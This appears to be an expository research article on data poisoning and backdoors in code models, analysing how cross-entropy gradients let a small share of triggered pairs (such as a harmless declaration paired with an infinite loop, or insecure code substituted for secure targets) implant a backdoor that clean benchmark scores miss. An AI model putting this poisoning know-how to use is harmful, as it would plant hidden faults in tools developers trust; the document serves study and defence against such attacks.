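# How code models memorise poisoned training pairs under cross-entropy training

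## What a poisoned training pair is, and what it means to memorise one

A code model is a neural network that reads or writes program code. Developers use these models to complete functions, turn a written description into code, summarise code in English and repair bugs. The models learn these tasks from training pairs, each of which consists of an input and the target the model should produce for it. Any large collection of pairs contains wrong ones, mostly through accident or careless processing. Somebody may also have altered some pairs deliberately so that the trained model gives an output its users do not want, which security researchers call data poisoning.

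Training lowers a number called the loss, which for code models is usually cross-entropy. The loss falls whenever the model gets better at reproducing its training targets, and a wrong target counts as much as a right one.

### From a pair to a training sequence

A model handles text as tokens, short pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The code `while(true)` might become four tokens: `while`, `(`, `true` and `)`. At each position the network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. To write code, the software running the model uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

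Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the network predicts the next token, or fills in missing ones, across a large body of scraped code. A common source is The Stack v2, which *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) puts at over 3 billion files in more than 600 programming and markup languages. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that most of it comes from the Software Heritage archive of public source code. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on a much smaller set of pairs for one task.

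For bug repair, the input is buggy code and the target is the corrected version. Researchers find such pairs in the histories of software projects. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) uses 16,899 pairs from open-source Java projects, each showing a bug fixed by a single-line change. Bugs2Fix, a larger Java dataset that often appears in poisoning research, has 46,680 training pairs, with inputs averaging about 185 tokens and targets about 152.

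To train on a pair, the developer's software feeds the network the input and then the target, one token after another. At each target position the network has the whole input and the earlier target tokens to go on, and the loss depends on the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. For a target of T tokens, the cross-entropy is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t)$$

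where y_t is the target token at position t and p_t(y_t) is the probability the model gave it. A target token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.001 adds about 6.9. The formula has no term for whether y_t is correct, and an improbable target token also brings a stronger correction to the network.

The sum covers only the target tokens. Developers usually leave out the input tokens when they fine-tune, since they want the model to write fixes rather than bugs. The loss therefore never scores the model on reproducing what an attacker puts into the input. That text affects training only because it helps the model predict the target. Pre-training on raw code doesn't divide the tokens into input and target.

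### Wrong by accident, and right for the wrong reason

A noisy pair has a target that is wrong by accident and shares no pattern with other noisy pairs. Such pairs are common in code summarisation, where the input is a function and the target is its comment. Shi, Mu and colleagues (2022), in *Are We Building on the Rock?*, identified 12 kinds of noise by manually sorting 1,600 code-comment pairs, 400 from each of four widely used datasets. The rule-based tool they then wrote to detect this noise flagged between 31% and 66% of the pairs in the full datasets.

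Many of the faults come from the scripts that built the datasets. One script cut a comment off at the line break, so a description of the high value "for an item within a series" became "returns the high value". Another dropped the Chinese words from a mixed-language comment and left "jsonarray bean list arraylist" as the target. Developers introduced other faults, such as a placeholder comment that reads "description of the method". When Shi and colleagues trained three summarisation systems on the cleaned data, BLEU-4, which measures the overlap of words or tokens between an output and a reference answer, rose by 27%, 21% and 24%.

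The range of 31% to 66% includes duplicated functions and faults on the input side, such as commented-out code left inside a method body, so it is not the share of wrong targets. The distinction between patternless noise and a misleading regularity is also not always clear in real datasets, because some of the noise has a pattern. In one dataset, stripping HTML tags left a stray "p" at the start and end of comments, which a model can learn as a rule.

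In a spurious pair, the target can be correct, but a harmless feature of the input happens to go with one output, and the model comes to rely on it. Suppose that in one dataset, nearly every method with `check` in its name needed a null test added. A model could learn to add null tests to any method with `check` in its name, and it would score well until it met one with a different bug. In code, names are the obvious candidate for such a feature, and *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) isolates their influence by renaming identifiers without changing the program's behaviour. The paper adds that names are usually useful evidence, and that neither people nor models should be expected to ignore them.

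An attacker can exploit a spurious feature without changing the training data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives an example from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in which a tennis ball already works as a trigger that changes a model's answer. The paper also argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, planted triggers are indistinguishable from features that were already there. If that is right, a poisoned pattern differs from a spurious one in whether an attacker put it there, and the training procedure has no access to that information.

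### Poisoned pairs, with and without a trigger

Most poisoned pairs in the research literature contain a trigger, a feature in the input that later elicits the unwanted output. The running example here is a toy case from *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). The original is an ordinary repair pair whose input is a short Java method that prints a string and returns a value. The poisoned version adds one line to the input, `int VAR = 0;`, a declaration that does not affect what the method does. It also adds an infinite loop, `while(true)`, to the target.

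The declaration is the trigger and the loop is the unwanted output. If training links the two, the model has learned a backdoor: it will answer a buggy method that contains `int VAR = 0;` with a "repair" that can hang the program, and it will repair other methods as usual. This is a toy backdoor, since a reviewer who reads the output would probably notice `while(true)`, but it suits an experiment because the output is easy to recognise automatically.

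Other poisoned pairs have no trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) examines an attack that leaves the input, a plain description of a programming task, unchanged and replaces the secure target code with code that does the same job but has a security hole. The trained model should then write insecure code for requests that resemble the chosen descriptions. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) classifies this as an "identity trigger", a trigger function that returns the input unchanged.

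A single poisoned pair may be no different from an accidental one, because programmers publish insecure code every day and describe it accurately. In a poisoned dataset, somebody has concentrated the bad targets on one sort of request, and that pattern is visible only across many pairs, if at all.

Poisoned pairs can get into a training set because, as Improta points out, developers collect fine-tuning data automatically from GitHub, or download it ready-made from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and rarely check its security systematically. Yang and colleagues add crowd-sourced collection, where contributors write the pairs themselves. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, describe the difficulties an attacker would face. The attacker could get altered functions accepted into a popular repository, or publish a repository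 and hope that a dataset builder collects it, but both take effort and would probably yield only a small number of poisoned pairs. Releasing an altered copy of a whole dataset would let the attacker choose how many pairs to poison, but most practitioners take their datasets from a few well-known institutions and would never download the copy.

### Storing a pair and learning a rule

Researchers use "memorisation" in several senses. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) describes two common ones, in which a network fits arbitrarily assigned labels or reproduces training data when it generates text. Another distinction matters more for poisoned pairs, and the running example illustrates it.

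If a trained model receives an exact poisoned input from its training set and outputs the infinite loop, it may have stored that individual pair, or it may have learned a rule that the declaration `int VAR = 0;` goes with a loop. Given a method that was not in the training data but contains the same line, the model would produce a normal repair in the first case and the loop in the second. A backdoor is mainly a learned rule, because an attacker gains little from a model that misbehaves on only a few dozen known inputs.

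A noisy pair follows no rule, so the model can fit it only by storing it. Triggerless poison falls between a noisy pair and the running example. The model has to extend the insecure pattern to new requests, but the condition for it is a loose resemblance between descriptions, whereas in the running example it is an exact line of code.

A single output does not show whether a model memorised the answer from its training data or worked it out. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that produces the correct 31-digit value of 2 to the power 100, which may have done either. They therefore divide the information a model holds into what they call unintended memorisation, which is information about its particular dataset, and generalisation, which is information about the process that generated the data.

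A backdoor is hard to classify in this scheme. It carries over to new inputs, as generalisation does, but its rule has no basis in ordinary code. A reference model trained only on clean data would assign the loop a very low probability, so the backdoor would count as unintended memorisation when measured against that model.

Theoretical work also uses "memorisation" for learning rules. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) studies classifiers, models that choose one label from a fixed list. It defines memorisation capacity, roughly, as the number of additional sets of inputs, irrelevant to the real task, that a class of models can learn to treat specially on top of a correct classifier. All inputs containing a particular trigger form one such set. Under the paper's conditions, a backdoor attack exists if the capacity is above zero and is impossible if it is zero. Large networks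 presumably have spare capacity, so the theorem is unlikely to rule out attacks on them, but it does show that a model with spare capacity can learn the trigger rule without losing any of its normal behaviour.

Some experimental evidence suggests that storing pairs and learning the rule can happen separately. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5+, a mid-sized code model, on 10,000 summarisation pairs, five of them poisoned with the same trigger. After four epochs (passes through the training set), the trigger worked on over 90% of unseen test functions. By the tenth epoch, it worked on about 25%. They think the model likely memorised the five poisoned samples whole and so stopped responding to the trigger in new functions. This is plausible with so few examples, but they inferred it from the falling success rate. Continued training on the 9,995 clean pairs could also have gradually weakened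 the rule. Testing the model on the five poisoned inputs after each epoch would help to distinguish these explanations, since only the first predicts that the model would keep producing the attacker's sentence for those inputs.

### Attack success rate, and why clean scores miss a backdoor

The standard measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate. Yang and colleagues take the test inputs, add the trigger to every one of them, run the model and count the outputs that contain the unwanted code:

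$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\big(b \subseteq M(x_i^{p})\big)$$

Here N is the number of test inputs, x_i^p is the i-th input with the trigger added, M is the trained model and b is the unwanted code, the infinite loop in the running example. The symbol 𝕀 stands for 1 if the output contains b and for 0 if it does not. Because the test inputs were not in the training set, a high rate is evidence of a learned rule. (Duplicated functions, one of the faults that Shi and colleagues found, would weaken that inference wherever the same code appears in both training and test data.)

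Papers define attack success differently, which affects comparisons between them. Wang and colleagues count a success only if the whole output equals the attacker's sentence, which is stricter than requiring the output to contain it. They also apply their formula to inputs without the trigger and call the result the false trigger rate. For an infinite loop or a fixed sentence, this rate should be close to zero in an unpoisoned model. For triggerless poison, a raw success rate means little without the rate of a model trained on clean data for comparison, because an unpoisoned model also writes insecure code some of the time.

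Developers do not normally run any of these tests, because they do not know the trigger. They test on clean data, which contains no triggered inputs, so the rule never applies. On Bugs2Fix, Yang and colleagues trained CodeBERT, a model with 125 million parameters, once on clean pairs and once with 1% of the pairs poisoned as in the running example. The clean BLEU score was 72.20 without the poison and 72.28 with it. The poisoned model's attack success rate was 96.72%, or roughly 5,640 of the 5,835 test methods. Anyone choosing between the two models by BLEU would have picked the poisoned one, by 0.08 points. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) warns that a stealthy trigger can lead developers to favour a model trained on poisoned data.

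Poisoning does sometimes lower a model's clean score. On Lyra, a dataset with only 1,600 training pairs, Yang and colleagues poisoned 2% of the pairs with a single trigger word, and CodeBERT's BLEU fell from 60.64 to 45.42. A developer would notice that drop, but the attack succeeded only 1.21% of the time. When they poisoned 1% of the pairs with a trigger of several words, BLEU barely changed, at 60.25, and the attack succeeded 15.76% of the time. The clean score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has a backdoor.

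## How cross-entropy pulls a model towards a wrong target

After each batch of pairs, the training software computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each number inside the network changed slightly. The software then moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient for one token is enough to work out much of what a wrong target does to a model.

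### The gradient for a single token

Let p be the probability the model gives the target token. The loss for that token is −log p, and its slope with respect to p is

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = -\frac{1}{p}$$

The slope is −2 when p is 0.5 and −1,000 when p is 0.001, and it has no limit as p approaches zero. But training cannot adjust p directly. It acts through the logits z, which softmax turns into probabilities:

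$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The correction that reaches the rest of the network therefore depends on the slope with respect to the logits, and softmax contributes a slope of its own. When the target's logit rises, p rises at the rate p(1 − p). This is tiny when p is tiny, because a small increase in the logit of a token with almost no probability leaves it with almost no probability. Multiplying the two slopes gives

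$$\frac{dL}{dz_{\text{target}}} = -\frac{1}{p}\times p(1-p) = p-1$$

The p in the softmax slope cancels the 1/p. *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2019) derives this for image classifiers, and *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general version for fine-tuning language models. Since training moves against the gradient, it raises the target's logit in proportion to 1 − p, which we can call the push. It lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability.

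| Probability of the target, p | Loss, −log p | Slope in p, −1/p | Slope of softmax, p(1 − p) | Push on the target's logit, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | −1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.999999 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | −1,000 | 0.000999 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | −2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | −1.11 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

In the running example, suppose that where the poisoned target has `while`, the model gives a probability of 0.95 to `System`, the start of an ordinary Java print statement, and 0.001 to `while`. The gradient pushes the logit of `while` up by 0.999 and the logit of `System` down by 0.95. The remaining 0.049 of downward push is spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Training on the pair once therefore makes `System` less likely and `while` more likely.

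If a model gives the wrong target token a probability of 0.001, the cross-entropy loss is about 66 times as large as for a familiar target token with a probability of 0.9. The slope of the loss with respect to the target's probability, p, is 900 times as steep. But the gradient on the target's logit is only about ten times as large, because its magnitude is 1 − p.

The push also hardly changes between p = 0.001 and p = 0.000001; it is roughly 1 in both cases. For the target to become as likely as all the other tokens together, its logit has to rise by about 6.9 relative to theirs in the first case and about 13.8 in the second. The less probable target should therefore take about twice as many steps under plain gradient descent.

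### When one pair in a hundred is wrong

The pushes from all the pairs in a batch add up. Suppose that 1% of pairs have `while` as the target at some position, the other 99% have the ordinary token there, and the model gives `while` a probability of 0.001 on all of them. In every hundred pairs, the wrong one pushes the logit of `while` up by 0.999, and the other 99 each push it down by 0.001, or 0.099 in total. The upward push is therefore about ten times the total downward push.

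The wrong pair outweighs the correct ones here because the model has already learned the correct ones. If the model still gave `while` a probability of 0.1 everywhere, the wrong pair would push up by 0.9 and the others would together push down by 9.9, so the wrong token would become less likely. *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024) gives the same explanation for mislabelled data in general. The gradient from correctly labelled examples dominates at first but shrinks as the model learns them, until the gradient from mislabelled examples dominates.

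What happens next depends on whether the model can tell the two groups of pairs apart. If it cannot, it has to give `while` the same probability on all of them, and the pushes balance when

$$0.01\,(1-p) = 0.99\,p$$

which gives p = 0.01, the share of wrong pairs. A model in this state does little harm. Software that always picks the most probable token would never write `while` at that position, and software that picks at random according to the probabilities would write it about once in a hundred times.

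With a trigger, the model can separate them. If all the wrong pairs contain `int VAR = 0;` and no others do, it can give `while` one probability on inputs with the declaration and another on inputs without it. No clean pair then pushes `while` down on the triggered inputs. The push of 1 − p stays above zero for as long as p is below 1, so the loss is lowest when p on those inputs reaches 1. (Finite logits never quite get it there.)

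In this example, the average loss at the position starts at 0.070. Raising the probability of `while` to 0.01 on every input lowers the loss to 0.056. The model can remove the rest, about four-fifths of the possible reduction, only by learning the backdoor, which means using the trigger to predict `while`.

### One rule or many exceptions

A deliberately simple model shows why a shared trigger matters so much. Let the logit of `while` be

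$$z = u + w\,g$$

where g is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and training can adjust both u and w. A pair with g = 0 has no effect on w, so the clean pairs cannot hold it down. On Bugs2Fix, the Java repair dataset, a poisoning rate of 1% means about 467 pairs. In one epoch all 467 push w upwards, and whatever the model learns from one of them applies to the rest.

A noisy pair has no feature like g. Suppose a developer fixed a bug and, in the same commit, changed a timeout from 30 to 60 for unrelated reasons. The target now contains a `60` that nothing in the input explains. The model could learn to write `60` whenever the input contains the word `timeout`, but if 200 other methods contain that word and keep their old values, the rule would add far more loss on those than it removed on this one. To fit the pair, the model has to recognise this particular method, perhaps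 from an odd variable name or an unusual combination of calls. Only the gradient from this pair trains it to do so, once per epoch.

To fit 467 noisy pairs, the model therefore has to learn something like 467 separate exceptions. Even if it only raised the probability of wrong tokens on every input, noisy pairs would gain less probability than poisoned ones, because their targets differ from one another. If 1% of pairs are wrong and their wrong tokens are spread evenly over 100 possibilities, each of those tokens settles at a probability of 0.0001, compared with 0.01 if all the wrong pairs shared one token.

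Large networks can store many exceptions to the patterns they learn. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) analyses a linear classifier that can fit noisy labels using input directions orthogonal to the one it needs for the real task. If the input has enough dimensions, the classifier can memorise every wrong label this way. Wang, Hua and colleagues trained a network with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 40% of the training labels wrong. The network reproduced 75.0% of the wrong labels and 96.2% of the right ones, and it classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly. These percentages may not apply to code models, because a single label out of ten is much simpler than a sequence of code tokens, but they show that a network can fit most of its wrong targets even when those targets share no pattern.

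There is some evidence of a shared rule for triggers inside a code model. Yang and colleagues reduced the hidden states of CodeT5, the internal numbers from which it computes its logits, to two dimensions and plotted them. The model had learned from Lyra, the small code-generation dataset, with a trigger word inserted several times into each poisoned description. Triggered and untriggered inputs were mixed in the plot after fine-tuning on clean data but separate after fine-tuning on poisoned data, as one would expect if the model had learned to detect the trigger. The plot covers only one model and one kind of trigger, and there is no matching plot for noisy pairs.

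If the gradient builds one rule from a feature that the poisoned pairs share, a trigger that varies from pair to pair should need more examples. Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of trigger on CodeT5 by poisoning 0.1% of Bugs2Fix, about 47 pairs. The attack succeeded 91.12% of the time with a fixed declaration as the trigger, but only 5.52% of the time with AFRAIDOOR, which fits different variable names to each input. That difference supports the idea, but a fixed function name, which is just as uniform as the declaration, succeeded only 0.04% of the time, so the shared feature must also be easy for the model to pick out.

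### Why the first wrong token carries most of the loss

In training, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the target, even where it would have written something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing, and Li and colleagues' fine-tuning loss has this form. In a poisoned pair, the earlier tokens include the attacker's, although people often describe them as the correct ones.

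Consider the four tokens of `while(true)`. The model has no reason to expect `while`. Once the training software has supplied it, however, an opening bracket is almost certain, because Java requires one. `true` is one of several plausible conditions, and the closing bracket is again nearly certain. With invented but reasonable probabilities, the figures might be:

| Target token | Probability, given the target tokens before it | Loss | Push on its logit |
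|---|---|---|---|
| `while` | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| `(` | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| `true` | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.8 |
| `)` | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first token accounts for about 80% of the loop's loss but only about 54% of the push, because the push levels off as a token becomes less probable, while the loss keeps growing. The two brackets contribute almost nothing in either column. The ordinary tokens elsewhere in the target also have little loss if the model already predicts them well. In bug repair it often should, since most of a fixed method is copied from the buggy one.

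To learn this backdoor, the model therefore mostly has to learn when to start the loop. Its pre-training data contained many loops, and after it writes `while` on a triggered input, the Java it has already learned makes the rest fairly likely. Other kinds of poison may require even less learning. For example, a target that calls a weak hash function instead of a strong one might differ from secure code in a single name.

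This concentration on the first departure is an inference from the formula. Recording the loss at each position of real poisoned targets, before and during fine-tuning, would test it. Li and colleagues provide some indirect support from mathematics. Before any fine-tuning, two language models already gave the tokens in their training solutions average probabilities of 0.81 and 0.76, so they had little left to learn from most of those tokens. Leaving the few tokens with a probability below 0.2 out of the loss raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 17.0% to 32.0%.

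A token with low probability under the model can still be correct. Li and colleagues also trained models on puzzles built from text drawn in large letters. Such text was almost absent from pre-training, so the models gave the target tokens an average probability of about 0.01. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 35.2% of these puzzles after training with cross-entropy, and none after training with a loss that gave improbable tokens less weight. The same difficulty arises on a small scale in bug repair. The tokens that fix a bug are where the target differs from the buggy code, so cross-entropy's push towards improbable tokens teaches the model real repairs as well as wrong ones like `while(true)`.

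### Whether the unbounded loss is to blame

Yang and colleagues attribute the overfitting to cross-entropy being unbounded. They write the gradient for the target token as −1/p times a term from back-propagation, where p is the probability the model gives that token. They argue that when poisoning makes a token with p near zero the target, the gradient becomes extremely large. The model then concentrates more and more on the poisoned data.

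As the poisoned token's probability p approaches 0, the loss and its slope in p grow without limit, but the gradient on the token's logit stays below 1 in size. This is because the chain rule multiplies the loss's slope by the softmax slope, p(1 − p), which shrinks as fast as 1/p grows. The gradient for each network parameter is the sum of the logit gradients, each multiplied by how strongly the parameter affects that logit. This sum can be large for other reasons, but a tiny p does not make it large.

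Wang, Hua and colleagues and Li and colleagues establish the logit formula but do not discuss backdoors in code models. Using the formula to argue against this explanation requires a short further step of analysis.

Yang and colleagues found that the backdoor appears later in training. They attribute the delay to early learning, the tendency of a network to fit the dominant patterns in its data first. The delay also counts against the original explanation, because if tiny probabilities produced enormous gradients, poisoned pairs should have their greatest effect at the start, when the model assigns their targets the lowest probability. The batch arithmetic above can account for a delay without any enormous gradient, since the poisoned pairs dominate the update once the gradients from the clean pairs have shrunk. Even if a gradient were larger throughout training, the steps would not be correspondingly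 larger, because AdamW, the training algorithm in these experiments, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient.

In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) compare cross-entropy with mean absolute error, which for a softmax output is 1 − p up to a constant factor, where p is the probability the model assigns to the label. The gradient of cross-entropy is 1/p times that of mean absolute error, so cross-entropy gives extra weight to examples where p is low. They argue that this helps with clean data, because training concentrates on the difficult examples, but can lead to overfitting when the labels are wrong.

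Cross-entropy's gradient at p = 0.001 is still 1,000 times that of mean absolute error when both are measured on the logits (0.999 against 0.000999). The ratio is this large because mean absolute error has almost no gradient there, while cross-entropy's is of ordinary size. Zhang and Sabuncu also say that mean absolute error treats every example equally. Wang, Hua and colleagues dispute this, since its gradient on the logits is greatest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero at both ends. They add that a high loss does not generally mean a high gradient.

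Gradient clipping, a standard technique that limits the size of each gradient, can fail badly when labels are wrong. In *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) proved this for a version of clipping applied to linear classifiers. On some data that such a classifier can separate perfectly, random label errors make the best solution under the clipped loss no better than guessing. This suggests that the trouble is not simply a gradient that grows without limit. Capping only the slope in p does limit the damage from such errors.

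Capping −1/p, the slope that Yang and colleagues blame, also changes the push on the logits, so this second result may not support the explanation from unboundedness. If the slope in p cannot exceed 10 in size, a target at p = 0.001 receives a push of about 0.01 instead of 0.999, and the push approaches zero as p does. Training with the cap nearly ignores very improbable targets, which is a much bigger change than removing an infinity.

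Other losses also suggest that boundedness is the wrong test of whether a loss resists wrong labels. Generalised cross-entropy, the compromise that Zhang and Sabuncu propose, is bounded, but Menon and colleagues point out that its slope in p is not. Its push on the logits still fades for improbable targets. Wang, Hua and colleagues built an unbounded loss that gives most weight to targets of middling probability. On the CIFAR-10 data with 40% wrong labels, the model trained with it fitted 6.5% of the wrong labels, against 75.0% with cross-entropy. The experiment used images and was run by the people who proposed the loss, but its result is hard to reconcile with the view that a loss must be bounded to resist wrong labels.

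*Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) reports that cross-entropy resists wrong labels better when the size of the logits is limited, which also bounds the loss. But the limit keeps p, the probability the model gives the labelled target, away from 1 as well as from 0. Pairs the model has already learned would therefore still contribute to the gradient, and the result does not show whether the improvement came from this or from the bound on the loss.

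The balance between the pushes from right and wrong labels seems to matter more than the maximum size of either. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a loss can resist wrong labels either by keeping larger gradients on examples the model already gets right or by reducing the gradient on those it gets wrong. In *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure the influence of wrong labels on training by the ratio of the average gradient from mislabelled examples to that from correctly labelled ones. They use gradients with respect to p, but the same comparison makes sense for logits.

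Cross-entropy pulls a model at nearly full strength towards any target to which the model assigns very low probability, and this pull fades for pairs the model has learned. This helps a small group of wrong pairs prevail late in training, and it does not require any gradient to become infinite.

Even in this form, the claim is about how readily training reaches the backdoor. The backdoor would lower the loss anyway, since any loss that falls as p rises is lowest on triggered inputs when p reaches 1. Robust losses give less weight than cross-entropy to targets to which the model assigns very low probability. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) similarly notes that the guarantees for these losses hold for unlimited data, and that with a finite dataset the model may still memorise its training labels. Zhang and Sabuncu's guarantees also assume that label errors do not depend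 on the input once the true label is known, and a trigger is designed to break that assumption.

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, generalised cross-entropy, a bounded loss, brought the attack success rate to zero or close to it in most tests. It failed when the trigger was the declaration `int VAR = 0;` and 1% of Bugs2Fix was poisoned. In those tests, the attack succeeded 91.04% of the time on CodeT5 and 96.29% on CodeT5+, compared with 98.82% and 97.44% under ordinary cross-entropy.

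## Tests with deliberately wrong labels in code datasets

In a real dataset nobody knows exactly which pairs are wrong, so it is hard to tell whether a model has memorised them. Researchers therefore add the errors themselves. They pick a known share of the training pairs at random, replace each target with a randomly chosen wrong one, and train the model as usual. Then they compare how well the model reproduces its training targets, including the wrong ones, with how well it does on test data that still has the original targets.

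As with accidental noise, a model can fit random targets only by storing individual pairs. The noise level also gives a baseline. If 25% of the targets are wrong, a model that has learned the task perfectly but stored nothing will match 75% of its training targets. A model that matches 95% must have memorised most of the wrong ones.

Tests with deliberately wrong labels come from image recognition. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label. A network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but scored 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing among ten classes would give. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) added ways to measure how training on noise differs from training on real data.

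### Sorting programs and method names

In June 2021, Rabin, Hussain and colleagues applied the test to code in *Memorization and Generalization in Neural Code Intelligence Models*. They used two networks, code2vec and code2seq, to predict the name of a Java method from its body. Both networks read a program as a set of paths through its syntax tree, which shows how the parts of the code are nested. code2vec merges the paths into a single vector and picks a whole name from a fixed list, whereas code2seq writes the name one part at a time.

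One dataset has 1,000 hand-selected sorting programs, each labelled with one of ten algorithms, such as bubble sort or merge sort, instead of a method name. The other, Java-Small, has about 700,000 methods from 11 GitHub projects. Rabin and colleagues replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training labels, trained for up to 50 epochs and tested each model on the original test set.

code2vec reached about the same training score on clean and noisy data, although it took slightly longer on noisier data. At 75% noise, a model that had memorised nothing could have matched only about a quarter of the labels, so code2vec must have memorised many of the wrong ones. code2seq could not fully fit the noisy data in 50 epochs.

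Both models generally did worse on clean test data as noise increased. On the sorting programs, models trained with 0 or 25% noise kept improving throughout training, while those with more noise levelled off early. With 50% noise, code2vec's test score fell as training went on. Some of the decline may come from having fewer correct targets rather than from memorising wrong ones, since each wrong target replaces a correct one. Training on only the untouched pairs would separate the two effects, but Rabin and colleagues do not report that comparison.

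### What the measures can detect

The usual score for method names is F1, which gives credit for getting part of a name right. If the correct name is `checkResult` and the model answers `check`, everything it wrote is correct (100% precision), but it found only half of the name (50% recall). F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

which gives 67% here. The F1 gap is the training score minus the test score, and a large gap normally suggests overfitting.

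The gap between training and test scores can be negative when the training data is noisy and the test data is clean. With 25 to 75% of the sorting labels wrong, code2seq scored higher on the test set than on the training set, as one would expect if it had learned the task without memorising many of the wrong labels. In an extended version of the paper, Rabin and colleagues found no consistent relation between the gap and the noise level, so the gap is of little use for judging a dataset of unknown quality. They suggest adding noise on purpose instead. If the training score barely falls, the model has enough capacity to memorise.

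Rabin and colleagues also record the predicted score, the probability the model gives to its own answer on a test program, right or wrong. This score tended to fall as they added noise, which they treat as a sign of memorisation. But a model can lose confidence without memorising anything. If it cannot distinguish the wrong pairs from the correct ones, its probabilities should match the proportions of labels in the data, so at 25% noise it would give the correct answer a probability of about 0.75. In the extended version of the paper, the change in confidence was particularly weak for code2vec, the model that memorised most. Lower confidence may therefore reflect noise that the model has failed to memorise.

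The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, describes how unevenly the loss is spread over the training programs. For n programs with losses L₁ to Lₙ, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|L_i-L_j|}{2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i}$$

Suppose four programs have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7, because the model has learned three of them and fails badly on the fourth. Three of the six pairs differ by 3.6, and the other three have equal losses. The double sum counts every pair twice, which gives 21.6, and the denominator is 2 × 4 × 4.0 = 32, so G is 0.675. If the losses are 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6, the same calculation gives 4.0 / 73.6, or about 0.05. A high value means a few programs account for most of the loss, and a value near zero means the losses are similar across programs, whether high or low.

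In the original experiments, the coefficient G fell as noise rose, and it fell further on the sorting programs than on Java-Small. But G depends only on the relative sizes of the losses. If a model memorised all four programs in the first example and every loss shrank a thousandfold, G would still be 0.675. The extended version partly supports this, since its code2vec curves were nearly the same at every noise level. The results are also hard to compare with those for images, because Arpit and colleagues calculated the coefficient from how sensitive the later loss was to each training example rather than from the losses themselves.

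The remaining measure is the critical sample ratio, the share of test inputs for which a very small change alters the model's answer. Arpit and colleagues slightly changed the pixels of an image. For code, Rabin and colleagues renamed one variable at a time to something like `var3`, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and counted a program as critical if any renaming changed the name the model predicted. A high ratio suggests that the boundaries between the model's answers are complicated, as they might be if the model had learned many exceptions.

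With code2vec, more noise generally raised the ratio, but with code2seq on Java-Small, the model trained on clean labels had a higher ratio than those trained with 25%, 50% or 100% noise. The ratio also fluctuated early in training, whereas Arpit and colleagues had seen a gradual rise. Rabin and colleagues conclude that the measure needs more study before anyone relies on it for code. It would also be a poor test for a backdoor, since an arbitrary renaming is unlikely to produce the trigger.

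### Why 75% noise did so little harm

On Java-Small, code2seq still did surprisingly well on clean test data when 75% of the training labels were wrong. Its score dropped steeply only at 100%. On the sorting programs, the scores fell fairly evenly as noise increased.

Rabin and colleagues suggest that the GitHub labels already contained a lot of randomness, so adding more made less difference. This is plausible for method names. In their illustration of the task, a model ranks `indexOf` first as a method's name, ahead of `getIndex` and `findIndex`. Any of these could be reasonable, but the training label records only the one the developer happened to pick.

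Another possible explanation does not require the original labels to be bad. Suppose 100 similar methods should all be called `getName`, but 75 of them receive random names instead. With many thousands of names to draw from, few of the wrong ones will coincide, so `getName` is still by far the most common label, with 25 occurrences. With only ten sorting labels, the 75 wrong answers would be spread over nine alternatives, about eight each, so the correct label would lead by much less. Java-Small is also much larger. If all its methods were in the training set, about 175,000 correct labels would remain, compared with at most 250 for the sorting programs.

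The extended version replaces the sorting programs with Java-Top10, which has 1,000 methods, also from GitHub, for each of ten common names, such as `equals` and `toString`. The difference between 0 and 25% noise was clearer on Java-Top10 than on Java-Small, which Rabin and colleagues take as a hint that Java-Small was noisy to begin with. But Java-Top10 also has far fewer possible labels, so the comparison doesn't establish this. They acknowledge that inferring the original noise from these results is circular.

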